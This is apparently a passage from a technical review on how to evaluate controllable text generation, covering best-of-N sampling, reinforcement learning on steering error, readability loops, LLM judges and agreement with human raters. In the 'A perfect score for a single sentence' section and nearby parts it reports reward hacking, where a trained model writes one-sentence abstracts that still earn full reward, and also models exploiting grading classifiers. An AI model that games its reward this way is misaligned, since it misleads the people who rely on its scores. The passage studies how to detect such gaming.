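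### Picking the best of many attempts

Chang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of their 2,048 rewriting requests up to 128 times. A program computed the steering error of every attempt and kept the attempt with the lowest error. With four attempts, the median steering error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 reached with one. Median orthogonality, which measures side effects, was 0.673, compared with 0.718 for the best model with a single attempt.

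This doesn't make Llama a better writer than GPT-4.1, which had no second attempt and no program to choose for it. But it does show that Llama can produce better rewrites than it usually does. If a share $p$ of a model's attempts are good, the chance of getting at least one good text in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each attempt has a $p$ = 1% chance of success, at least one of four attempts succeeds 4% of the time, and at least one of 128 succeeds 72% of the time. Llama also improved slowly, and doubling the number of attempts never lowered its median error by more than 0.031.

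Choosing rewrites by formula could have favored texts that had little to do with the source. Chang and colleagues checked the chosen ones with a judge and reviewed the suspicious cases by hand. At least 2,046 of the 2,048 passed, whether the program chose from 4 attempts or 128. But the judge only had to decide whether both texts could be about the same event or story, so a rewrite with a changed fact could pass.

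### Training on the steering error

Chang and colleagues then trained the same model with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and an algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. They used only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed one of them. The model produced 64 rewrites per request, and the algorithm used the eight with the lowest steering error and the eight with the highest. A penalty limited how far the model moved from its original behavior.

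They tested the result on 1,024 requests with new source texts. They also trained two versions on only one part of the steering error. These are the averages:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
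| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error reduced it from 0.300 to 0.119. This is a large improvement, but the untrained model was a very weak starting point. Its miscalibration was 0.986, where a program that returned every text unchanged would score exactly 1. The untrained model's rewrites also stayed close to the source, averaging 0.864 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 1. After training, the average was 0.529.

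The trained model also did much better than the best of 128 attempts, which still missed by 68% of the requested change on average, so for many requests probably none of the attempts came close. The sampling method may have contributed, because it excluded every token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one. Still, training seems to have done more than bring out rewrites that the model already produced occasionally.

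Training also takes less total computing time than searching after a roughly estimated 40,000 requests. Training took about six days on a single graphics processor, while a full search run with 128 attempts per request took up to eight hours.

The version trained only on orthogonality had almost no side effects, but its miscalibration of 1.463 is worse than that of a program that changes nothing. Its reward penalizes only side effects, and moves in exactly the wrong direction don't count as side effects. The version trained only on miscalibration had more than twice the side effects of the untrained model, and even its miscalibration was higher than that of the version trained on the full error. Chang and colleagues suspect that a reward for only one part gives the model too little guidance, since very different texts can get the same reward.

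### Did the side effects go away?

Training on the full steering error did not reduce average orthogonality, which went from 0.147 to 0.160. Chang and colleagues report a drop from 0.147 to 0.121 in their text, but 0.121 is the value for the best of 128 attempts. All three values are far below the medians of around 0.7 in their main experiment, partly because when a request is to change one of two attributes, only the other can show a side effect.

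The untrained model's score looks better than it should because the model returned 135 of the 1,024 texts unchanged. If each copy counts as 0, the other 889 rewrites averaged 0.169. The trained model never copied, so its 0.160 is about the same as the untrained model's score on the texts it edited. Orthogonality also measures side effects relative to the size of the change, so a similar score means larger side effects in absolute terms for the trained model, which changed its texts more.

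Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both attributes, which the model had not seen in training. These are the average orthogonality scores:

| Requested changes in difficulty and formality | Untrained | Best of 128 | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

They interpret the disappearing gap as a sign that the model learned to control the two attributes more independently. But about nine tenths of the change comes from worse performance on requests to move both attributes in the same direction. A model that habitually raises difficulty and formality together can do well on such requests without controlling them separately, and training may have removed that habit. Even so, a model with independent control should do well whether the requested directions match or differ,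 and this one did about equally poorly in both cases.

The trained model's rewrites contain both real changes of style and changes that mainly improve its scores. In its chatty rewrite of the news story about a talent show, adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the words and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%, and both increases lower the formality score. The model also wrote that a singer was "getting roasted". The formula doesn't measure slang, so the model probably drew on informal language it had learned before. But it used "like" and "totally" so often that the result reads like a parody.

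The trained model was supposed to make the story about the farewell party more formal but easier to read. It replaced "the girl i like" with "The individual I have a romantic interest in". The full rewrite has a reading grade of 5.8, down from 6.0, but many readers would probably find the original easier.

### Measuring and correcting in a loop

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a program send its text back for corrections. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, did this for reading passages at five levels of difficulty. Each level is a range for the average grade given by four readability formulas, such as 6 to 8 for level 1 and 14 to 20 for level 5.

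With a single prompt, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote text in the right range 31.6% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 21.1% of the time. Their texts were about two or three grades too easy at the two lowest levels and about nine to twelve grades too hard at the two highest. Qiu and colleagues found the reverse for health answers, which fell further short of the target at higher grades. If the prompt gave a level but no grade, the models may have interpreted "level 5" as meaning as difficult as possible.

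In the loop, a program measures an existing passage and decides whether the model should replace words, restructure sentences or do both. It accepts an edit only if the text moves into the target range or closer to its middle, and keeps enough of the source's content. The loop ends when the text is in range or after five rounds. The success rates were 92.5% for GPT-5 mini, 95.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 98.8% for Grok, with fewer than two rounds needed on average.

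Repeated attempts alone would probably not have achieved this. At a success rate of 31.6%, three independent attempts would include a success 68% of the time, or less often if the model keeps making the same error at the same level. The comparison isn't exact, since the models wrote new passages in the single-prompt test but edited existing ones in the loop. The loop also used many tokens. GPT-5 mini averaged 19,605 per accepted passage, though the passages the models wrote had targets of only 300 or 600 words.

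To protect the content, the program checks what share of the source's names, numbers and keywords is still in the edited text:

$$\text{fidelity} = 0.45 \cdot \text{names kept} + 0.35 \cdot \text{numbers kept} + 0.20 \cdot \text{keywords kept}$$

An edit needs a score of at least 0.72, or 0.85 in some cases. A text that keeps all names and keywords but loses four of its five numbers scores exactly 0.72. Accepted texts averaged 0.92 to 0.93. But the check only detects missing items, and Zhou and colleagues point out that "increased by 20 percent" could become "decreased by 20 percent" and still pass.

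They also call their success rates "close to tautological" as evidence about difficulty, because the loop edits each text until the formulas give the right number. The results show that a program can reliably bring a text to a given readability score, but they don't show that the text is then at the right level for a reader, especially since splitting sentences is one of the easiest ways to lower the score.

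A program can also intervene while the model is writing. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) trains a small network, called a value function, to predict from the model's internal activations how well a response will score. During writing, it changes the activations in the direction that raises the prediction. The method aims for responses that people prefer, not for a requested amount of an attribute. To aim for a target value $z^*$, a developer could train the value function $V$ to predict the amount of humour, for example, and repeatedly adjust the activations $h$ to reduce the squared miss:

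$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\, \nabla_h \left(V(h) - z^*\right)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The prediction would be another measure that can go wrong, since changing the activations may bring it to the target without making the text any funnier. A tester would have to measure the finished text separately.

### A perfect score for a single sentence

In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a model exploiting its reward. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to write synthetic abstracts of biology papers without revealing private training data. Each request sets eight fields, such as the research area, the organism and the kind of experiment. A second language model reads the abstract and fills in the same fields, and the reward is the share of fields that match. The fields describe content, not style, but a reward based on a style judge could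 fail in the same way.

Ordinary reinforcement learning increased the number of matching fields but shrank the abstracts to short summaries. One is a single sentence about memory and nerve connections in fruit fly larvae, whereas real abstracts in this collection average about 300 tokens. It still scored 8 out of 8. The request included "no specific disease mentioned", which is easy to satisfy by writing very little. It also specified an experiment with repeated samples of cells or animals. The sentence mentions no samples, so the second model must have inferred them.

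The reward couldn't reveal this problem, but a separate measure did. MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones, fell sharply during training.

Hu and colleagues solved the problem by giving the model good examples to imitate during training. For each request, they had the original model write several abstracts and kept the one with the most matching fields. They then trained on a combined objective:

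$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ starts high, so that the model keeps writing proper abstracts, and then falls gradually. The resulting model matched about as many fields as the one trained only on the reward, and its MAUVE score stayed high.

The evidence for better control is weaker than the evidence for better abstracts. The same language model selected the examples, gave the reward and measured the final match, so any tendency to infer missing details would affect all three steps. However, the improved model also produced better results on a separate classification task, which gives some support from outside the training measure.

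### When the same classifier guides and grades

Using one classifier both to improve texts and to grade them creates a similar problem. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, present a method that takes requests such as "joy 0.9, humour 0.85" for up to 17 attributes. After a first draft, trained classifiers score the text on each attribute, and a language model turns the misses into instructions for a rewrite. The process aims to minimize

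$$E(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \left|C_i(x) - T_i\right| + \sum_j \beta_j \left|C_j(x) - C_j(x_{\text{prev}})\right|$$

where $C_i(x)$ is the classifier's score for attribute $i$, $T_i$ is its target value, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are weights. The second sum covers side effects, because it grows when attributes that the rewrite should leave alone differ from the previous version.

Li and colleagues report "classifier-based accuracy" as their main result and mention no separate classifiers for grading. If the same classifiers both guided the method and graded its output, accuracy should rise with every round, whether the texts improve or merely suit the classifiers better. On one collection of stories, accuracy rose from 74% after one round to 86% after two and 90% for the full method.

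The paper also includes ratings from five people, who scored the texts from 1 to 5:

| Stories and method | Classifier accuracy | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| ROCStories, prompting | 89.5% | 4.73 |
| ROCStories, fine-tuning | 79.0% | 4.33 |
| ROCStories, C3TG | 90.4% | 4.74 |
| WritingPrompts, prompting | 80.0% | 3.24 |
| WritingPrompts, fine-tuning | 75.0% | 3.65 |
| WritingPrompts, C3TG | 85.6% | 3.65 |

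On WritingPrompts, the classifiers score C3TG more than ten points above fine-tuning, but the human ratings of the two are identical. On ROCStories, the classifier scores and human ratings agree better. Li and colleagues describe the human ratings as covering all requested attributes but label them "topic" in their results, so the raters may have judged only part of what the classifiers measured.

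A classifier's score may be the probability that a text is joyful, as is common for such classifiers, rather than a measure of how joyful it is. A mildly but unmistakably happy sentence can then score 0.99, and a request for "joy 0.7" would mean a text whose joyfulness is somewhat doubtful, not one that is moderately joyful.

Classifiers can also influence a method before any text is graded. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steer models that gradually fill in a whole text instead of writing it word by word. For two of the four models, they located style in the activations by comparing reviews that a classifier had labelled formal or informal. If that classifier tended to label long reviews as formal, for example, the steering might partly control length. A grading classifier with the same bias would then count longer texts as successes.

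### Checks that the model wasn't trained on

A tester can guard against these problems with a second measure that isn't used to train the model, choose texts or adjust settings. Suppose training raises the share of texts at the requested level of formality from 60% to 90%, according to the classifier used for the reward. If the share rises from 60% to 88% on a second classifier, the improvement is probably real. If it rises only to 63%, the model has mostly learned to exploit the first classifier.

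The second measure has to measure something different from the first. Zhou and colleagues record a fifth readability formula that doesn't affect their loop, but it uses sentence length and syllables per word, like the Flesch-Kincaid grade. Asking readers comprehension questions about the passage would be a more independent check.

Two judges may also share the same errors. Gehrmann had several language models decide whether a source article supported a summary, and compared their answers with human ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time, but the models tested matched the human answers only about 70% to 74% of the time. A second judge from another company is better than none, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that both are right.

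*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a held-out check for a different task. An AI agent wrote tests meant to be difficult for two models, and the researchers then gave the tests to a third model whose results the agent never received. The third model scored 39 on the hardest test, which the agent built with detailed human guidance, compared with 80 on a test the agent designed alone. The first two models also scored much lower on the guided test, so its difficulty did not come only from those two models' particular weaknesses.

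A held-out measure loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between versions of a model. Each choice favors versions that happen to do well on it, so it gradually becomes another target. A tester can avoid this by saving one measure for the final comparison.

The check on meaning also has to suit the kind of damage the method might cause. Counting names and numbers catches deletions but not reversed claims. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a model that decides whether one statement follows from another. Using this model in both directions could detect facts that the rewrite lost or invented.

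Finally, someone has to read the texts, including a random sample and the ones with the best scores. The random sample shows what users would typically get, and the best-scoring texts are the most likely to contain tricks. The one-sentence abstract had a perfect score, so a tester who read only the failures would have missed it.

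## Do automated scores agree with human readers?

Elgaar and Amiri scored their model with the same programs that had set its targets. They argue that these programs give an exact measure, so people don't need to check how accurately the model controls its attributes. Their human raters scored only fluency. But Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) found in *Readability Reconsidered* that popular readability formulas often fail to match what people find easy or hard, so they call for "more rigorous validation of metrics".

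When an automated score and a human reader disagree, which one is right depends on the attribute. If a reader counts 14 words in a sentence and a program counts 15, a recount with an agreed rule resolves the difference. If a reader struggles with a text that a formula places at grade 6, recounting syllables won't help, because the formula only estimates how hard people find a text.

Elgaar and Amiri's 40 attributes include plain counts, such as the numbers of words, sentences and nouns, but also a readability level and a score for the age at which people learn words. If a user writes for people with aphasia, automated scoring can confirm that a text has the requested values, but not that these readers can understand it.

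Humour and politeness exist only in how people perceive a text, so an automated judge's ratings of these qualities are worth little until someone has compared them with human ratings.

### Reading difficulty

Belem and colleagues compared 23 measures on five collections of English texts:

- 180 summaries of scientific papers, which an expert wrote at three levels of complexity
- 1,000 excerpts from CLEAR, a collection of literary and informational texts whose difficulty scores come from about 111,000 pairwise comparisons by 1,100 people
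- 897 explanations by GPT-4, which people sorted into elementary, high school and graduate level
- 117 explanations that people had put together, with the same three levels
- 2,295 school texts for grades 1 to 12

They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is roughly the share of text pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A correlation of 0.6 therefore means about 80% right and 20% wrong. In this table, a positive value means that the measure tends to rate harder texts as harder. The last column gives the measure's average rank among all 23, where 1 is best:

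| Measure | Science summaries | CLEAR | GPT-4 explanations | Human explanations | School texts | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, three levels | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Judge, scale of 0 to 100 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| Number of difficult words | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 8.6 |
| Flesch-Kincaid, as a grade | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 11.6 |
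| Flesch-Kincaid, as reading ease | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 11.8 |
| Average sentence length | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 16.4 |

The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, beat the formulas on every collection. Even a simple count of difficult words had a better average rank than any formula. On CLEAR, the judge put roughly 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68% for the Flesch-Kincaid grade. So when a judge and a formula disagree about which text is harder, the formula may be wrong. This could explain some of the disagreements Chang and colleagues found between their judge and the formula, though their judge was a much smaller model.

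The grade and the reading-ease score both use average sentence length and average word length, but their results for the science summaries differ. The reading-ease formula gives word length almost three times as much weight, relative to sentence length, as the grade formula does. The simpler summaries had slightly longer sentences, which probably worsened their grade more than their reading-ease score.

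Two of the researchers sorted the reasons people gave for 90 of their ratings of GPT-4's explanations, to find out what readers respond to. Most reasons concerned wording. People also rated some texts as elementary because of their examples and analogies, and others as high school or graduate level because that is when students learn the topic. A formula can partly measure difficult wording through word length, but it can't detect a helpful analogy.

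The comparison may favor the judge. The science summaries and school texts are labelled by the level they were written for, not by how readers rated them. Two of the judge's three versions also received the same instructions as the people who had labelled GPT-4's explanations. None of the five collections includes a test of whether people understood the texts, like the gap-filling test behind the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The results are therefore good evidence that a judge can predict how difficult a text seems, but weaker evidence that it can predict what readers will understand.

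A judge with a fine scale may also make only coarse distinctions. On the school texts, which cover 12 grades, the judge scored from 0 to 100, but 81% of its scores were one of three numbers. A tester can't learn much from such scores about whether a model hit grade 7 or grade 8.

A measure's name doesn't guarantee that its scores will agree with human readers, either. One trained model that rates "readability" ranked 21st on average, and its scores did not correlate with the labels for either set of explanations. A related model that rates "professionalism" had an average rank of 4.2. Belem and colleagues suggest that the readability model mostly checks whether a text is clear and correct, which nearly all of these texts were.

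### When the test data produce the agreement

A measure's agreement with human readers can depend on which texts are tested. Word count correlated with the difficulty labels at 0.46 on GPT-4's explanations, almost as well as the judge did, but at only 0.15 on the human explanations. The GPT-4 explanations that seemed harder also tended to be longer, so a tester who used only GPT-4's explanations might conclude that word count measures difficulty.

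Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, found a more serious problem with measures of content preservation, which check whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of its source. Many researchers score rewrites by their similarity to the source, but a large change of style makes a text less similar even if the meaning stays the same.

Earlier studies had found that the similarity between a rewrite and its source agrees fairly well with human ratings. Pauli and colleagues suspected that this agreement came from the particular rewrites in those studies. If the successful rewrites happen to stay close to the source and the failed ones don't, similarity will predict the ratings without measuring meaning.

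They therefore built a test set of 500 rewrites in which this link doesn't hold. Each source sentence has two rewrites. One changes the style a lot but keeps the content, while the other stays close to the original wording but contains an error. For example, a headline about the Chinese president having lunch with the Brazilian president becomes one about lunch with the Brazilian first lady. Three people rated each rewrite. These are the correlations between the measures and the human ratings of content preservation:

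| Measure | Rewrites by existing systems | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (similarity, trained on human ratings) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The judge looks slightly worse than two of the similarity measures on the older rewrites, but it is the only measure in the table that still agrees with human readers on the new ones.

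The new set deliberately combines errors with small changes of wording, so testers can't use it to estimate how often similarity would mislead them in practice. It may also make the judge look better than it is, because GPT-4o mini wrote 400 of the 500 rewrites and inserted the errors on purpose, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones. On rewrites by people, the judge's correlation was 0.59, still the best of all the measures.

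Pauli and colleagues also tested how well the judge rates the strength of the style change, which is closer to what a test of fine-grained control needs. Its correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 on five older collections and reached 0.63 on the new set.

People had also rated fluency in four of those older collections, and in all four their fluency ratings predicted their style ratings better than the judge did. In one collection of simplified sentences, people's simplicity ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with their fluency ratings and 0.59 with the judge's scores. A measure that recognized only fluent writing could therefore appear to be an excellent measure of simplicity on that collection. Perhaps the better systems were better at everything, or raters who liked a sentence gave it high marks on every question.

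The range of the texts matters as well. If a measured value is again a true value plus an independent error, with standard deviations $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_e$, the correlation between measured and true values is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

Suppose a readability measure's errors have a standard deviation of 2 grades. In a collection that runs from children's stories to contracts, where grade levels have a standard deviation of 4, its scores would have a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. The correlation would fall to 0.45 among texts whose grade levels have a standard deviation of only 1. A measure that easily separates children's stories from contracts may therefore be of little use for telling grade 7 from grade 8.

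### Recognizing a person's style

When a user asks a model to "write like me", there is no scale for the target style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether measures can identify which of two texts is closer in style to a sample of someone's writing. It uses 636 samples from eight kinds of writing, including emails, song lyrics and news.

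The table gives the share of correct choices. StyleDistance is a trained network that places texts in similar styles close together.

| The two texts | GPT-4.1 as a judge | BLEU | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by the same author, one by another author in a different kind of writing | 96.1% | 86.9% | 92.6% |
| One by the same author, one by another author in the same kind of writing | 80.7% | 70.0% | 66.5% |
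| Both by GPT-4o, only one of them written with a sample of the author's style | 67.8% | 63.1% | 57.5% |

The first task requires little sensitivity to style. A song lyric and a research abstract use different words, so even BLEU was correct 87% of the time.

Only the last task matters for testing a model, and GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU on that task was not statistically significant. Both texts answer the same request and come from the same model, so they have much in common.

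It's also unclear how many of the 32% of choices counted as wrong were really wrong. Jangra and colleagues assumed that the text written with a style sample was closer to the author's style. But when they read the output, they found it often lacked the author's ellipses, unusual capitalization and niche slang. If GPT-4o ignored what was distinctive about an author, the two texts may have been equally far from that author's style, and no measure could have identified the closer one.

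Small judges did badly even on the easiest task. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 16% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it often answered "both" or "none", which counted as wrong. In a separate comparison of prompts, Jangra and colleagues allowed it to answer only A or B, and it scored 53%, still hardly better than chance.

### How well do people agree?

Human raters don't always agree about style. Jangra and colleagues showed three raters 396 pairs of texts, one written with a style sample and one without, and asked which better reflected the author's style. The raters could also answer "both," "neither," or "can't tell the difference." They agreed 64% of the time, which seems reasonable for a question with five possible answers.

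However, the raters chose one of the two texts in only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 cases, and "both" was the most common answer. Two people who answered "both" 80% of the time without reading anything would agree at least 64% of the time. The raters may therefore have agreed mainly that they saw no clear difference.

When readers did choose a text, their choices showed little agreement with the automatic measures beyond chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was at most about 0.10 for any measure, and 0.08 for GPT-4.1. These values are uncertain because readers made so few clear choices.

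Reading level is easier to judge, but only for simple texts. An and Han (2026), in *DLM-SWAI*, steered models that fill in a text gradually. Three people then received sets of three texts and had to decide which was elementary, which intermediate and which advanced:

| Intended level | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80% | 100% | 95% | 91.7% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 85% | 55% | 56.7% |
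| Advanced | 35% | 85% | 60% | 60.0% |
| All | 48.3% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 69.4% |

The average of 69% is only slightly above the 67% expected from someone who always recognized the elementary text and guessed the rest. The readers knew that each set contained one text of each level, so a person guessing this way would be right about half of the others on average. Reader 2 clearly saw a difference between the two higher levels, but the other two readers did little or no better than guessing on those levels.

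To correct for agreement by chance, An and Han report kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Agreement between readers, corrected for chance, was 0.48. Since every reader used each of the three labels equally often, two readers would agree by chance a third of the time, so they must have given a text the same label about 66% of the time.

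These results don't show whether the readers misjudged the texts or the models wrote them at the wrong level. If a model was asked for an advanced text but wrote an intermediate one, a reader who correctly called it intermediate would be marked wrong. An and Han could have checked the readers' accuracy by giving the same readers the original news articles, which exist in three versions at known levels.

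Testers can still check a measure against readers who disagree with each other. The average judgment of many readers is more stable than any one reader's, because their quirks partly cancel out. The difficulty scores in CLEAR draw on about a hundred thousand comparisons for this reason. With only three readers, a tester can't tell whether a low correlation is due to the measure or the readers.

### Checking the judge

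An and Han gave the original articles to their judge, GPT-5 mini, which identified the right reading level in 89% of cases. On requests that people had rated for politeness, it was right only 72% of the time. It recognized 86% of the neutral requests, but only 59% of the polite ones and 51% of the impolite ones.

A model that wrote perfectly polite, neutral and impolite requests might therefore score only about 72% with this judge. An and Han report 64% and 60.5% for their method on two models. Without the check on human texts, a reader would compare these scores with 100% and underestimate the method.

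Labroo and colleagues asked three people to check GPT-4.1's rankings on attributes such as humour and clarity. Each person looked at six rankings, one per attribute, and gave each ranking 1 point if they agreed, 0.5 if they somewhat agreed and 0 if they disagreed. The total was 14 out of 18.

This check is weak support for the judge. People saw the judge's ranking before giving their opinion, and it's easier to accept a plausible order of five texts than to arrive at the same order independently. Three ratings per attribute are also too few to show whether the judge is good at assessing formality but poor at assessing clarity. It would be better to have people rank the texts without seeing the judge's answer.

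The study has more informative data on position bias, from the trial that led the researchers to use pairs. In that trial, two other judges, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, ranked five texts at once, shown in random order. An unbiased judge would have put the first text it saw last in about 20% of cases. For humour, Llama put it last in 39% of cases and Qwen in 67%. But when the texts also varied at random in persuasiveness, the figures fell to 13% and 4%. Because the bias changed direction, a tester can't remove it with a fixed correction.

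Showing each pair in both orders, as Labroo and colleagues did for their main results, cancels out a judge's preference for one position but doesn't make it better at telling the texts apart. A tester can learn more by reporting how often the verdict changes when the texts swap places. If it changes in 30% of pairs, the judge's verdicts on those pairs are unreliable.

People may carefully check a benchmark's requirements without checking its automated judge. For UltraBench, Yun and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to extract requirements about theme, style and tone from web texts. People then reviewed 200 examples, looking for a passage that supported each requirement, and found full support in 197 (98.5%).

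This confirms that the requirements fit the original texts, but it is not evidence about GPT-4.1's later judgments of the tested models' output. Agreement was probably also easy to reach, since a person looking for a casual passage in a blog post will usually find one.

### A procedure for reading by hand

A tester can avoid most of these problems with modest effort. Suppose a model has written texts at five levels of humour for several hundred prompts, and a judge has scored them.

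1. Choose the texts. Draw a random sample of prompts to estimate how well the model and the judge do overall. Then add perhaps 20 texts with the best scores and 20 with the worst. Report these 40 separately, because they are not typical.
2. Remove anything that gives away the answer, such as the name of the model, the requested level, the score, and opening lines like "Here is a funnier version".
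3. Pair texts from neighbouring levels of the same prompt, such as 2 and 3, and put each pair in random order. Ask which text is funnier, and allow "I can't tell" as an answer.
4. Mix in a few pairs from levels 0 and 4 to see whether the raters are paying attention. Also repeat some pairs in the opposite order, since people can have a position bias too.
5. Have at least three people rate the same pairs independently. Don't tell them how many texts there are at each level. If possible, repeat part of the test after a month, as Jangra and colleagues did, to see whether the raters agree with themselves.
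6. Ask about fluency and meaning in a separate round, so that a clumsy sentence doesn't lower the rating for humour.
7. Have the raters write a short reason for each choice before they see any scores.
8. Reveal the scores and reread the pairs where the raters agree with each other but not with the judge. Note what the judge missed.

About 100 pairs for each step of the scale are enough for a rough answer. If raters were guessing, the share of correct choices would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a result of 60% would be two standard errors above chance. The tester should report each step separately. If raters choose the higher level in 85% of pairs from levels 0 and 1, but in only 52% from levels 3 and 4, readers can't tell levels 3 and 4 apart, even if the judge ranks all five texts perfectly.

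The report should give raw agreement, kappa, and how often raters used each answer. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of pairs. If each picks the left text half the time and the right text half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If each answers "I can't tell" 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly between left and right, chance agreement is 66% and kappa is 0.41.

Having raters compare pairs of texts shows whether they perceive the right order, but not the right amount. To check the amount, the tester can give raters one example text per level and ask which example a new text matches best. To check reading level, the tester can ask people from the intended audience to answer questions about the text or fill in missing words.

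The notes can help improve the measure. Belem and colleagues sorted readers' reasons into five categories, with two people working separately to check that the categories were clear. If many notes mention missing slang or ellipses, the tester can count these features with a program or name them in the judge's instructions. The tester then needs new texts to check the revised measure, because it was fitted to the old ones.
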